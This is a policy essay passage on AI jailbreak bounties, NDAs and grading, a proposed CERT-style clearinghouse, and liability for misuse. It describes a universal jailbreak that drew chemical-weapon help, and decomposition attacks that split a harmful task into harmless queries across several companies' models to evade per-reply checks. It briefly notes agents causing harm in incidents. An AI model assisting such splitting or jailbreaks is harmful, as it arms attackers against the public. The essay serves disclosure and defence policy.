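Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to developers grading reports about their own models. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to decide that a jailbreak was minor. Most don't publish the rubric they use, and a finding that one company puts in its top category might hardly interest another. In its biology bounty, for example, Anthropic grades answers against an internal rubric and pays only for jailbreaks that, in its sole judgment, reveal substantial harmful information.

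Outsiders cannot check the grades, because the NDA prevents a participant who thinks a company has underrated a serious jailbreak from showing it to anyone else. The NDA may also prevent them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

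Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a biology jailbreak. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for universal biology jailbreaks in January 2026, and its general bug bounty gave an e-mail address for jailbreaks in May. But a form doesn't answer their main objection, because the company still decides how serious the report is. Barton-Cooper submits jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which developers and governments pay to test models. Their experience is a reason to take the complaints seriously, but the complaints still need checking because both authors have an interest in the outcome.

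They ask developers to make some changes now:

- publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply, and let an outside expert hear appeals
- limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period
- let researchers tell governments and other affected developers
- accept reports all year, on cyber as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

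If a company overruled the outside expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics. This is clever because the company keeps the final say but can't use it often without people noticing.

They eventually want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by one standard and notify every affected company at once. They would model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software vulnerabilities since 1988. Researchers give the affected companies a limited time to fix a flaw before publishing it, so no company can keep a finding secret. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same center, although developers don't have to respond.

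Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarized a similar proposal from 34 authors. They found that many researchers don't report flaws, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They proposed a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith research and a center to pass reports on. CNAS wants government bodies to do the grading and to meet with developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

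A clearinghouse would be particularly useful for attacks that use several companies' models. Suppose a researcher shows that three companies' models would each answer one of the questions about the bids. If the researcher reports this to each company separately, each will see a permitted question and a correct answer, and can reasonably close the case. A clearinghouse would see all three answers and could ask the companies for a joint response. But it would learn only what researchers reported, so it would not detect an attacker who split the questions among the three models.

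The name given to the problem can determine whether a report of it is accepted. A center that accepts only reports of jailbreaks, and defines jailbreaks by forbidden replies, would reject a report of an attack made of individually harmless steps. It would accept the report if it used Longpre and Appel's broader term, "flaw".

Deciding when to publish a decomposition attack is harder than deciding when to publish a software flaw, which researchers can usually disclose safely once the company has repaired it. A developer may never be able to block a decomposition attack without refusing honest users. Researchers who wait for a fix might therefore never publish, and publishing after a few months could give attackers a method that still works. A general warning would avoid some of the danger but give other researchers less to check.

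Transluce, an outside evaluator, gives developers advance notice of "security vulnerabilities" under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. To qualify, a weakness must be widely considered undesirable, give malicious users meaningful uplift, and have a specific technical fix that is feasible. Universal jailbreaks generally qualify. Most other weaknesses in a model's safeguards count as "behavioral flaws", which Transluce handles under different rules. A decomposition attack could give an attacker a great deal of uplift but have no feasible, specific fix, so it might count as a behavioral flaw even if it were more dangerous than many jailbreaks.

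### Who is liable for the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if safety were a property of the model, liability would be fairly simple, because a company would be liable only when its guarantees failed. This rule applies the output test to liability, and under it only the attacker would be liable for harm built from permitted answers. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that safety is a property of the model, but admit that nobody yet has a good way to allocate liability for misuse.

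One proposal is to start with anyone who hosts a model, whether its weights are open or closed, and require them to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. It is based on the "least cost avoider" principle from legal theory, which gives the duty to prevent a harm to whoever can do so at the lowest cost. In the disputed cases, that party differs from case to case.

| Case | Who could prevent it most cheaply | How |
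|---|---|---|
| Someone infers the winner from the town's model | The deployer | Keep the result out of the model until the announcement |
| One account asks a developer's model for all the parts of a dangerous tool | The developer | Review the account's requests together |
| Someone turns an ordinary business letter into a phishing e-mail | The e-mail provider | Scan the attachment and the links |
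| Someone splits a task among unconnected accounts at several companies | Unclear | Each company would have to burden honest users or share their data |

Most of the argument is about the last case, which the principle doesn't resolve. But the principle does show why a single rule for all decomposition attacks would be a mistake. Holding the developer liable for the town's leak would be unfair, and excusing the developer in the second case because each reply was harmless would be too lenient.

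Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks, because plaintiffs could later use the documents to show negligence. A company might ignore a jailbreak report for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with testing. A developer that finds a forbidden reply can fix it and avoid bad publicity, but one that finds a form of misuse it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway. They conclude that outsiders should lead such tests.

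A developer that links suspicious requests to detect decomposition attacks creates a record that it could have recognized an attack, while one that checks each reply separately can truthfully say that it saw nothing wrong. A duty to monitor would remove the advantage of not linking requests, since failing to look for attacks would itself be a breach.

Lawmakers have proposed both limiting and expanding developers' liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced models. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October, Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third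 parties include people who never used the model, such as the bidder whom the losing bidder threatened. But they would still have to trace the harm to the model, and in a decomposition attack the developer's records might contain only ordinary questions and correct answers.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive and then withdrew it, leaving a gap in EU law. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the consequences with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who argues for a renewed European approach. They considered the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies that build, adapt and deploy an AI system. Recent incidents in which agents caused harm, some of them during testing, have made this problem more urgent. Decomposition attacks make responsibility even harder to assign, because an attacker can use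 models from several such chains at once.
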